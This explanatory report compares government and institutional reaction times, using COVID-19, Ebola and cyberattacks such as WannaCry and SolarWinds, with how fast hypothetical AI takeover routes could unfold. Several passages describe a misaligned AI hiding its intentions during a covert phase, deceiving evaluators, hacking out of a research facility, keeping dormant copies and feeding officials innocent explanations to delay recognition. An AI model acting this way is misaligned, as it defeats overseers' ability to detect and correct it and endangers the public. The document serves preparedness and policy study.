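# Government and institutional reaction times compared with the speed of AI takeover routes

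## What would it mean for an AI takeover to outrun a government?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains power over human affairs that people cannot take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk as an advanced AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society at large intend. Forethought distinguishes an AI takeover from a human takeover, in which whoever controls a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) takes power.

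An AI takeover outruns a government when it becomes irreversible before the government can finish responding. For a government to respond, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, officials have to agree on what is happening, a person with the right powers has to decide what to do, and the decision has to reach the people or machines that carry it out. Whether people could stop a takeover therefore depends on time as well as strength.

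### Takeover, loss of control and the three routes

Policy papers more often discuss loss of control, which is broader than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on active loss of control, where systems undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes passive loss of control, where people gradually cede it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), severe enough disruption could also make people lose control without any AI gaining it. Every takeover is therefore a loss of control, but an AI system that wrecked a country's infrastructure without coming to rule anything would cause a loss of control without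 a takeover.

An AI system might win power in three main ways. In a persuasion-led takeover, it gets officials, soldiers, voters or company staff to hand over their power by convincing, deceiving or bribing them. In a cyber-led takeover, it breaks into the computers on which governments, banks, power grids and its own off-switch depend, and keeps control of them. In a weapons-led takeover, it uses or threatens force, for instance with engineered pathogens or armed drones, until nobody can resist.

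These names describe only the main method in each route, and a real attempt would probably mix them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents a scenario for the US government in which an AI company lets a new model automate much of its own research, speeding it up tenfold by early estimates. The model earns employees' trust with useful findings and gives its allies inside the company arguments against colleagues who want stronger safety measures. It is also getting close to being able to hack out of the company's secure research space and copy itself to a remote data centre. The scenario involves both persuasion and hacking, and it is hard to say which matters more.

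### Four delays and one test

The decision cycle runs from the start of a threat to the moment a response takes effect, and it consists of four delays. The detection lag runs from the start of the threat to the first signal that someone notices. The recognition lag runs from that signal to agreement on what is happening and how serious it is. The authorisation lag then lasts until someone with the power to decide does so, and the execution lag lasts until that decision affects the threat.

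The scenario by Wasil and colleagues illustrates the early delays. Its evaluators doubt they could tell whether the model was lying or planning a future deception, so the detection lag could last until the model acts openly. Some employees are worried but do not know whom in government to contact, so their warning does not reach officials.

Officials may be slow to recognise a loss of control even when the signs reach them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, ran two tabletop exercises (crises that participants play through around a table) and found a marked gap in how people understood the consequences of losing control. Two exercises are thin evidence, and the institute ran them to test an assumption it already held. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics,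 and Preparedness*, reviewed the definitions of loss of control in use and found no agreed one. A 2025 US Senate bill counts any system that behaves contrary to its programming, which includes many ordinary faults, while other definitions apply only when there is no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues fear both false alarms and missed early warnings. Without a settled definition, officials will take longer to agree that a loss of control is happening.

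Authorisation tends to take longest for the most drastic measures. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment measures into classes, from isolating a single facility to the emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure. Because the top class could harm billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical supplies, he requires very high confidence in the facts and a decision at the highest political level. He adds that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. He also distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it. If the authorities restore networks while dormant copies survive on people's devices, the danger returns almost in full, so the execution lag continues until the measure has a lasting effect.

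Set against these delays is the warning time, which runs from the first noticeable signal to the point of no return, the moment after which no available response could restore human control. A response is in time only if

recognition lag + authorisation lag + execution lag < warning time.

The inequality assumes that someone reads the signal when it appears. If the signal sits unread in a log for a week, the right-hand side shrinks by a week.

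Detection lag strongly affects the warning time, although it does not appear in the inequality. If an attack needs a certain amount of time to get from its first step to the point of no return, officials lose whatever part of that time passes before they detect it, and they cannot recover it by responding faster. An institution with a quick chain of command and poor sensors can therefore do worse than a slower one that detects the threat early.

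The point of no return, which ends the warning time, can move too. Gruetzemacher mainly distinguishes scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and he argues that engineers can shift cases from the second group to the first. His examples include human-held physical shutdown switches for energy infrastructure and hardware that accepts only cryptographically authorised commands. Measures like these delay the point of no return. He also describes a short window after a capable system has escaped but before it has built redundant infrastructure, when it still depends on computers that the authorities can identify. After the window closes, a government order achieves much less. Nobody can see the point of no return during a crisis, so officials will have to guess their deadline.

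### Two older accounts of delay

Economists have argued about a similar problem since the 1940s. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Friedman (1948) argued against constantly adjusting taxes, spending and money, partly because policy comes late. He divided the delay into three lags. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings paper on that debate, describes the first as the time between the need for action and its recognition. According to an article from the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, the second runs from recognition to a change of policy, and the third from that change to its effect on the economy. Economists now group them into an inside lag, which lasts until the authority has acted, and an outside lag, which lasts until the action takes effect.

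John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the other account in the 1970s. In his model a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts, then starts again. The table compares both accounts with the four delays.

| Delay | Economic policy | Boyd's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inside lag: the data come in | Observe |
| Recognition | Inside lag: officials see a problem | Orient |
| Authorisation | Inside lag: officials decide | Decide |
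| Execution | End of the inside lag, then the outside lag | Act |

The two accounts match closely, but Boyd's involves an enemy who hides, which a recession does not do. Boyd advised disrupting the enemy's loop as well as speeding up one's own. A misaligned AI system that was good at deception would be this kind of opponent, and could deliberately lengthen the recognition lag by giving officials an innocent explanation.

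Friedman argued that lags are long and variable, so a remedy may arrive after conditions have changed and make matters worse. The same could happen in an AI takeover. A network shutdown that comes after the AI system has moved elsewhere would do all its harm to the public without reducing the threat.

### What a delay costs

Some threats grow by a fixed amount each day, and a day's delay against them costs a day's growth. Others double at regular intervals, as infections and self-spreading malware can in their early stages. For these, a delay multiplies the size of the threat by

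2^(delay / doubling time).

If a threat doubles every week, a one-day delay lets it grow by about 10 per cent. If it doubles every day, the same delay makes it twice as large, and if it doubles every six hours, sixteen times as large. If it doubles every hour, it grows by a factor of 2^24, or roughly 16.8 million.

Suppose a piece of malware starts on one machine, and the number of machines it controls doubles every hour. If a million machines are vulnerable, it controls all of them after about 20 hours, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. We will treat that as the point of no return. An alarm that goes off at hour 10, when the malware controls about a thousand machines, gives ten hours of warning. If experts need two hours to agree on what they are seeing and the fix needs two hours to work, the official who must approve it has less than six hours to do so. If approval takes a full day, the fix takes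 effect at hour 38, eighteen hours after the malware took the last machine, which is practically the same as no response.

Better sensors would not have been enough. An alarm a thousand times more sensitive, triggered by the first machine, would have added only ten hours of warning, for a total of 20, while the response takes 28. Under exponential growth, each doubling of sensitivity adds only one doubling time of warning. Shortening the day-long approval would help far more here, and an automatic halt would remove that step.

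The formula holds only while growth stays exponential, and real spread slows as targets run out or defenders change their behaviour. It also fits some routes better than others. The number of hacked computers can double quickly because each one can attack others, but weapons need materials and factories, and winning over the dozen people who matter in a ministry is not a doubling process. COVID-19, the best-known case of harmful delay, grew exponentially at first. Cases doubled over days rather than hours, yet governments still found the arithmetic hard to act on.

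### Where the clock starts

Any estimate of the speed of a takeover depends on when the count starts. According to a reader's summary (2020) of *Superintelligence*, the influential book by philosopher Nick Bostrom, a takeover happens in phases. A system first improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent. It then prepares covertly, possibly hiding its intentions from its programmers so that they do not shut it off. It pursues its goals openly only in the last phase, overt implementation.

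A takeover prepared in secret might last a day if measured from its first open move, or years if measured from its first covert step. Investigators have the whole covert period to find the plot, but a government that misses it has only the open phase in which to respond. A slow route can therefore look fast if its slow part goes unnoticed. Persuasion is the obvious candidate, because building trust takes a long time and leaves few traces, while the vote or order that exploits that trust may take an afternoon.

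IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay on a philosophy website, argues that a digital system that does not age could gain by extending the covert phase over spans that human planners rarely consider. The argument is speculative, and developers may replace a system while it waits. Gruetzemacher argues the opposite, that systems aware of their coming replacement may take significant risks. Such impatience would shorten the covert phase and might produce clumsy attempts, which people are more likely to catch.

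The first signal is no easier to pin down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from the intelligence services, which separate an indicator (a behaviour that would point to a threat) from an indication (evidence that the behaviour has occurred). They name seven indicators, including scheming, deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and report evidence for all seven in experiments, academic research or deployed products. They grade the danger from level 0, where nothing has been observed, to level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.

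Warning time and recognition lag are best measured from the first signal of the particular attack. Earlier evidence that such attacks are possible gives institutions a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that one is under way. If a laboratory finding of deception counted as the first signal of a future takeover, both periods would already have been running for years. If only a level 4 event counted, such as strategic concealment together with measurable harm, they might not start until very late.

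### Abrupt or gradual

People who study these risks disagree about whether there would be a distinct attack whose speed could be measured. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis holds that the danger lies in abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The accumulative hypothesis holds that smaller harms build up until society can no longer absorb a shock.

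The usual argument for abruptness is that if AI systems can do AI research, better systems will produce still better ones, and capabilities may jump too quickly for any legislature to respond. Wasil and colleagues build their scenario on this assumption. The objections collected in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the public dispute over AI risk, mostly challenge it. Some critics say that engineers will build advanced AI iteratively, with people guiding the process and adding controls as they go. Others say that physical and infrastructural limits would increasingly slow any system that tried to improve itself.

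These are serious objections to the idea that AI capability could jump suddenly, but they are weaker objections to the idea that an AI could seize power suddenly. A system could become more capable at a steady, well-documented pace, behave well throughout, and still act all at once when it judged that it would succeed.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without any AI system plotting or seizing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and spend, but also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, the second reason weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to represent its citizens, and companies that gain from automation can spend their gains on shaping policy and opinion. The usual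 measures may look excellent throughout, with rapid growth and new technology, while people lose the ability to steer these systems.

On this account, the warning time could be decades and governments might still fail the test, because the recognition lag would be even longer. Gruetzemacher calls a similar process slow capture and adds that human skills decline during it. The execution lag then grows too, because a government cannot switch off systems that its staff no longer know how to work without.

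Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He argues that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is rarely how people have behaved when a technology threatened them. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and similarly, the expectation of overwhelming AI could provoke mobilisation and conflict well before the technology arrives. If he is right, public alarm might end the recognition lag early, though it might also leave governments busy with unrest when they need to respond to AI. He does not estimate how quickly these mechanisms would work, and he describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic. Kulveit and colleagues do expect resistance, but they think that competitors who adopt AI will displace the people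 who resist. The two sides disagree about whether opposition can hold out against that competition, and past technologies are a weak guide if AI can replace most human work.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis falls between the two pictures. In it, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption wear down institutions for years, until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. The catastrophe is fast when timed from the shock. Officials would have to respond with agencies, courts and public trust already damaged by the earlier harms, so each of the four delays would probably be longer than it is today.

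## How long did health authorities and governments take to act on COVID-19 and other epidemics?

COVID-19 is the best-documented case of governments responding to a threat that keeps doubling, and nearly every step has a date. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in the first half of December 2019. On 31 December the city's health commission announced a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of it that day. Chinese scientists generated the first genome of the new virus on 3 January 2020, and it became public on 10 January, according to *Chapter 1* of an official British technical report on the pandemic. The week's delay mattered because laboratories abroad needed the sequence to build a test.

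The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm the WHO then had. The WHO declared one on 30 January, a month after the Wuhan notice. China had sealed off Wuhan on 23 January. Italy imposed Europe's first national lockdown on 9 March, and *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) lists eight more European countries that had followed by 16 March. The United Kingdom locked down on 23 March, 83 days after the notice.

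### Where the time went

Governments abroad learned of the outbreak at about the same time, after a detection lag of roughly three weeks. Their responses then differed greatly.

*Jonathan Van-Tam was ‘seriously concerned’ by Covid threat in January 2020* (Lott-Lavigna, 2023) reports that England's deputy chief medical officer was alarmed more than two months before lockdown. Yet when the government's emergency committee first met on the virus, on 24 January, the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the public that the risk was low and the country well prepared, according to the Health Foundation's *Government holds first COBR meeting on 2019-nCoV*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, later concluded that the threat should have been clear by the end of January, the BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* reports. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February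 2020 "a lost month".

Poor monitoring made this worse. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes the failure to see the virus spreading inside the country to limited testing and surveillance. It became clear only by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated. The official count was then about 590 cases and 10 deaths. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not conceive how fast exponential growth would turn such small numbers into very large ones. If cases doubled every four days, 590 would become almost 19,000 in 20 days.

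Deference to the WHO also contributed to the delay. Containment, the attempt to trace and isolate every case, had failed by 12 March. According to BBC coverage of the inquiry's report, Whitty preferred to wait for the WHO rather than have Britain be the first to abandon containment.

The British recognition lag was 73 days, counted to 13 March. Authorisation was much faster. On 16 March, ministers advised people to isolate, quarantine their households and keep their distance, and a week later they ordered a lockdown. They did not have to wait for an emergency statute because they relied on public health law already in force. Hallett found that they had no plan for a lockdown or for leaving one.

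The execution lag depends on whether the effect is measured in infections or in confirmed cases. Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases kept growing until some time between 3 and 7 April, 11 to 15 days after the order. Most of that gap exists because people take days to develop symptoms and get tested. The order may have cut infections almost at once, but for about two weeks nobody could see whether it had worked.

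The United States announced its first case on 21 January and declared a public health emergency on 31 January, but then failed to track the virus's spread. Test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) contained a faulty component, and until 29 February federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests. On 25 February a senior CDC official, Nancy Messonnier, warned Americans that the virus would spread within the country and might cause severe disruption. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and issued distancing guidelines on 16 March. There was never a national lockdown, but California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March, and most other states did the same over the following weeks.

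On 31 December, the day of the notice, Taiwanese officials boarded planes from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and pneumonia before they got off (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020, *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*). The government activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, one day before it confirmed its first case.

| Delay | United Kingdom | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks |
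| Recognition | 73 days, to 13 March | 56 days, to 25 February | Less than a day |
| Authorisation | 3 days to advice, 10 to lockdown | 20 days, to the federal guidelines | Less than a day for flight checks, 20 days for the command centre |
| Execution | 11 to 15 days until cases began to fall | Weeks, state by state | Hours for flight checks |

Recognition was the longest delay in Britain and the United States, although if the US emergency declaration of 31 January counts as recognition, the longest US delay was authorisation, at 45 days. In Taiwan the longest delay was detection, which the government could do little to shorten because the outbreak was in another jurisdiction.

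Taiwanese officials identified the disease no sooner than the British did, and on 31 December nobody in Taipei knew what it was. Officials there took a modest measure that made sense under almost any explanation, so they did not need to agree on how serious the threat was. British ministers had left themselves only a measure so disruptive that they wanted to be sure before taking it.

### What one week cost in England

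The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". The Inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown was a mistake, but blames ministers for making it unavoidable. If they had introduced the milder measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Delay therefore lets the threat grow and also means that only more drastic measures will still work. As Gruetzemacher argued for AI containment, drastic measures need the most certainty and the most senior approval.

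The inquiry also said that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021) describes the method.

Their model moves simulated people of different ages from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, with separate paths through hospitals and care homes. They fitted it region by region to deaths, hospital admissions, test results, contact surveys and antibodies in donated blood. Once it reproduced the real epidemic, they ran it again with different dates for the first lockdown. In the simulations, locking down a week earlier cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range with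 a 95 per cent probability under the model) of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. The headline 23,000 is the difference between the first two figures, with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000.

As a rough check, the delay formula gives growth of 2^(7 / doubling time) over a week's delay, so the result depends on how quickly infections were doubling. The 16 March minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, recorded a doubling time of five to six days. The 23 March minutes gave three to four days for patients in intensive care. A modeller's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later gave 3.7 to 4.2 days for mid-March.

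| Doubling time | Growth in one week |
|---|---|
| 5 to 6 days (SAGE, 16 March) | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
| 3 to 4 days (SAGE, 23 March, intensive care) | 3.4 to 5.0 times |
| 3.7 to 4.2 days (estimate in hindsight) | 3.2 to 3.7 times |

Officials who believed the first row considerably underestimated the harm of waiting a week. They were estimating how fast the epidemic was spreading from the same poor data that understated its size.

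The estimate made in hindsight implies that an epidemic stopped a week sooner would be about 70 per cent smaller. Arnold and colleagues got a similar result from a much simpler model. They estimated that confirmed cases grew by 21 per cent a day before any measures and 6 per cent a day under voluntary measures, then fell by 4 per cent a day under lockdown. They then ran 100,000 simulations in which these changes in growth happened seven days earlier. Cases fell by 74 per cent and deaths by about 34,000, and time in full lockdown could have halved, from 69 days to 35. The smaller effect that Knock and colleagues found may be due to features the formula leaves out, such as care homes, where they found infections still rising during the lockdown.

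The sharpest criticism came from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) objected to the inquiry's claim that modelling "has established" the figure, because models depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. He also confirmed with Ferguson that the modelled scenario brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March, whereas the inquiry's summary mentioned only the lockdown.

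On Arnold and colleagues' figures, infections were growing at about 6 per cent a day by 16 March, or a factor of 1.5 over a week. If ministers had kept the voluntary measures that day and added the legal order at the same time, the order alone would have made the epidemic about a third smaller, rather than three-quarters smaller. Most of the benefit in their model comes from taking any action at all during the week of 9 March, when growth was still unchecked.

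The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson go further, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). They say that the model has to assume how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that many had already cut their travel and contacts before 23 March. This is a fair point, because people are more cautious when they are afraid, and a week earlier there had been fewer deaths to frighten them. Their complaint that the work never appeared as a peer-reviewed study is weaker, because Knock and colleagues published their study in a scientific journal. The inquiry conceded that "established" was too definitive, but it did not withdraw the 23,000 figure.

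The online magazine UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. If that is right, acting one week earlier could hardly have halved them. But the average covers places that locked down at very different stages, so it is weak evidence of the effect of a week of unchecked growth. The English estimate also includes the voluntary measures.

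Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that British statistics tended to overplay the risk of the disease and underplay the risks of the response. In slides of the same title, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths and intensive-care occupancy had peaked by 10 April 2020, sooner than policymakers expected. Deaths trail infections by several weeks, so the early peak suggests that infections may have begun to fall before the lockdown order could have had much effect. This would weaken the case for the order, but not the case for acting earlier. Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come sooner.

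The 23,000 figure is therefore uncertain. Separate models estimate that starting a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, but they all assume that people would have responded in the second week of March much as they did in the third.

### The second wave, when everyone knew

By autumn 2020 the British governments had far better tests and data, and scientists had been predicting a second wave for months. If the governments had been slow in the spring only because they hadn't recognised the threat, they should have responded quickly in the autumn.

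On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised a short lockdown of fixed length, which officials called a "circuit breaker". England had limited gatherings to six people on 14 September, and it responded to the advice with a weaker measure, local tiers of restrictions that began on 14 October. Knock and colleagues estimate that in most regions the tiers did not stop the epidemic from growing. England's second national lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after the advice. The Welsh government received advice to tighten restrictions on 5 October and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. In Northern Ireland, ministers from rival parties disagreed, then settled on four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers wanted six.

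Scotland acted faster, with strict measures aimed at local outbreaks, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The inquiry thinks England might have shortened or avoided its lockdown by acting in late September or early October.

In the spring, then, most of the delay was in recognising the danger. Better information shortened that delay in the autumn, when most of the time was instead spent authorising a response that ministers disliked. An authority that improved only its monitoring of AI systems could likewise recognise a danger sooner but still be slow to authorise a response.

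### Ebola, a slower threat

Authorities acted much more slowly on West Africa's Ebola epidemic than on COVID-19, though Ebola also spread more slowly. The first known patient, a young boy in Guinea, died in December 2013. Local health services alerted the ministry on 10 March 2014, and the WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March, with 49 cases. A week later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it unprecedented, while a WHO spokesman described it as still relatively small. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after announcing the outbreak, when about 1,700 cases had been reported. The same step took 30 days for COVID-19.

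The outbreak went unnoticed for about three months, and institutions then took even longer to decide how serious it was. There were more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths before it ended.

The doubling time explains much of this. In September 2014 the WHO Ebola Response Team estimated it at 15.7 days in Guinea, 23.6 in Liberia and 30.2 in Sierra Leone. By the delay formula, a one-week delay let the Ebola epidemic grow by 17 to 36 per cent, while the same delay more than tripled the COVID-19 epidemic in England. At the English rate, infections would have doubled 34 times in 138 days, enough in principle for one infection to grow to more than the world's population.

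Ebola spreads through contact with the bodily fluids of people who already have symptoms, so responders could find and break the chains of infection even late in the epidemic. The same institutions, acting the same way, would have failed to contain something that doubled every few days and spread undetected.

### A stopwatch for outbreaks

Frieden and colleagues (2021) proposed the 7-1-7 target in *The Lancet*. Under this target, a country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day and complete an initial response within another seven days. The response includes steps such as starting an investigation, confirming the disease in a laboratory and treating patients safely.

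Bochner and colleagues (2023) then checked how often outbreaks met this target. Working with Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, they used the records of 41 public health events from 2018 to 2022 to reconstruct the date of each step.

| Step | Events that met the target, of 41 |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 (54 per cent) |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 (71 per cent) |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 (49 per cent) |
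| All three | 11 (27 per cent) |

The sample is small and comes from countries that were trying out the target, so it does not give a world average. It probably overstates how well countries detect outbreaks, because it excludes those that nobody noticed. Resolve to Save Lives, which promotes the target, took part in the research. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the events missed at least one deadline, and these were mostly known kinds of threat, for which health workers had names, tests and manuals.

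The target also sets no time limit for debating how serious an event is. Notification takes a phone call or a form. The debate falls between notification and response, and it took ten weeks in Britain and, for Ebola, more than four months at the WHO. A country can complete its early response steps while its leaders still think the event is minor.

A country that met all three deadlines would take up to 15 days. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about thirteenfold in that time, which a health service might still manage. A threat that doubled every hour could double 360 times in 15 days, but it would run out of targets within the first day or two.

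### Why the fast responders were fast

Wang, Ng and Brook attribute much of Taiwan's speed to preparations it made after its 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a related and deadlier coronavirus. In 2004 Taiwan set up a national command centre for health emergencies, so by January 2020 it already had a body that could give orders across ministries. Within about five weeks the centre had put at least 124 measures into effect, including border controls, checks on people in quarantine and mask rationing. Officials linked the health insurance database to immigration records within days, so that doctors could see whether a patient had travelled to an affected area. In 2020 Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths and imposed no national lockdown.

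In 2015, MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea after a single traveller brought it home. A shortage of tests had hampered the response, so the country changed its law to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed COVID-19 cases, health officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and asked them for a kit. The officials approved the first one on 4 February. When a large cluster broke out in the city of Daegu later that month, the country could test thousands of people a day. Daily new cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and fell below 100 by the middle of March, without a national stay-at-home order.

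Both governments had therefore made some of the slowest decisions years earlier. They had settled who was in charge, what data officials could use and how a test could be approved ahead of the normal queue.

Being an island helped Taiwan, which could screen everyone who arrived. But Britain is an island too, and Taiwan had heavy air traffic with China and hundreds of thousands of citizens living there. Preparedness on paper was a poor guide to how countries would respond. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' readiness for epidemics, had placed the United States first and the United Kingdom second. British planners had prepared mainly for influenza, and Hallett found that the health department's assurances of readiness were misleading and helped make ministers complacent.

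Taiwan and South Korea were prepared for a coronavirus epidemic because they had recently been through smaller ones, SARS and MERS. Those outbreaks were frightening enough that the governments changed their laws, but not severe enough to bring the governments down. It is uncertain whether governments will experience a smaller AI crisis first, and a system that waited to act until it was sure of winning would not cause one.

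## How long do cyber incident-response teams take to find and stop an attack?

Cybersecurity also survived an early shock and learned from it. On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and kept reinfecting the same machines until they had no capacity left for other work. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), the Morris worm halted about 10 per cent of the early internet in under 24 hours, and no emergency team or plan existed to respond.

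University programmers worked out overnight how to stop the worm, but many sites had already disconnected from the network and could not receive the instructions. A friend of Morris sent an anonymous warning that explained the fix, but a clogged mail relay delayed it for more than a day. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Governments and companies now run hundreds of such teams.

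### Two attacks that were obvious at once

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. It began spreading at about 8.45 a.m. London time on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals began reporting locked computers to the health service's IT body at about 1 p.m., and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m.

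At about the same time, Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in Devon, saw that the malware tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing anything else. He registered the address for about ten dollars to study the traffic, and he needed nobody's approval. WannaCry was written to stop if it got a response from the address, so new infections no longer locked files. Hutchins had not known that registering it would have this effect.

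The spread therefore lasted a little over seven hours and was stopped by luck. Preparation should have prevented much of the harm, because Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw 59 days earlier and the health service's IT body had urged hospitals to install it. Britain's National Audit Office later found that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. It also found that the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack, so at first nobody was sure who should lead the response.

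NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and had been hiding a back door in its updates since 14 April. They used the back door to release NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine into the networks of multinational companies. The malware looked like ransomware, and researchers took about a day to establish that victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

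One researcher found a partial defence within hours, a small file whose presence stopped the malware from running. But administrators had to create the file on each machine before NotPetya arrived. Ukrainian police seized the software firm's servers on 4 July, a week after the attack. The Danish shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

### Two attacks that stayed hidden

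SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. On 26 March 2020 it began sending customers an Orion update in which hackers had planted a back door, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In December the security company FireEye noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. FireEye found that hackers had stolen its tools, traced the break-in to Orion and told SolarWinds on 12 December.

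The official response then took three days. On 13 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, and by 15 December SolarWinds had released a clean version. Removing the hackers from networks they had already entered took months.

On this account, detection took 261 days and nearly everything else was quick. But Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed an Orion server contacting an unfamiliar system in late May 2020. The department asked Mandiant, then part of FireEye, to investigate, and also contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw. The inquiry lapsed in July. If that signal counts as detection, detection took only about two months, and recognising the attack took more than six months after that. Capable people had the right evidence, but from one server they could not tell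 that thousands of organisations had the same problem.

A group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon broke into American phone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon. They obtained call records and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed the campaign on 25 October 2024, and agencies from 13 countries later traced the group's activity back to at least 2021. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in January 2025 that her staff had earlier spotted the same hackers on federal networks without realising they belonged to this campaign.

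AT&T and Verizon announced on 29 December 2024 that they had cleared their networks of intruders. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the carriers, ruled in January 2025 that the law required them to secure their networks, then withdrew the ruling in November.

| Delay | WannaCry | NotPetya | SolarWinds | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 4 hours | 74 days from the first tampered update | About 2 months | Up to 3 years or more |
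| Recognition | About 3 hours | About a day | More than 6 months | Unknown |
| Authorisation | None needed | 6 days, to the police raid | 1 day | 83 days from confirmation, to the FCC ruling |
| Execution | Minutes to stop the spread, a week to end the emergency | Too late for the first wave | 2 days for a clean version, months to remove the hackers | Unclear, as the FCC withdrew its ruling |

WannaCry and NotPetya disabled computers, so victims knew immediately that something was wrong. The SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon hackers wanted to read their victims' data unnoticed, so they kept the machines working. A misaligned AI system in the covert phase of a takeover would have the same reason to keep them working.

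### Fixing, ordering and blaming

The technical fix, the official order and the public naming of a culprit came in a different sequence for each attack. The table measures time from the day each attack became public, or for Salt Typhoon from the first official confirmation.

| Attack | Technical fix | Official order | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | About 7 hours | Major incident declared the same day | 7 months, to North Korea |
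| NotPetya | Same day, but machine by machine | 7 days | 233 days, to Russia's military |
| SolarWinds | 2 days | Same day | 23 days as "likely" Russian, 123 days to a named Russian agency |
| Salt Typhoon | 65 days, by the carriers' own account | 83 days | Same day, to China |

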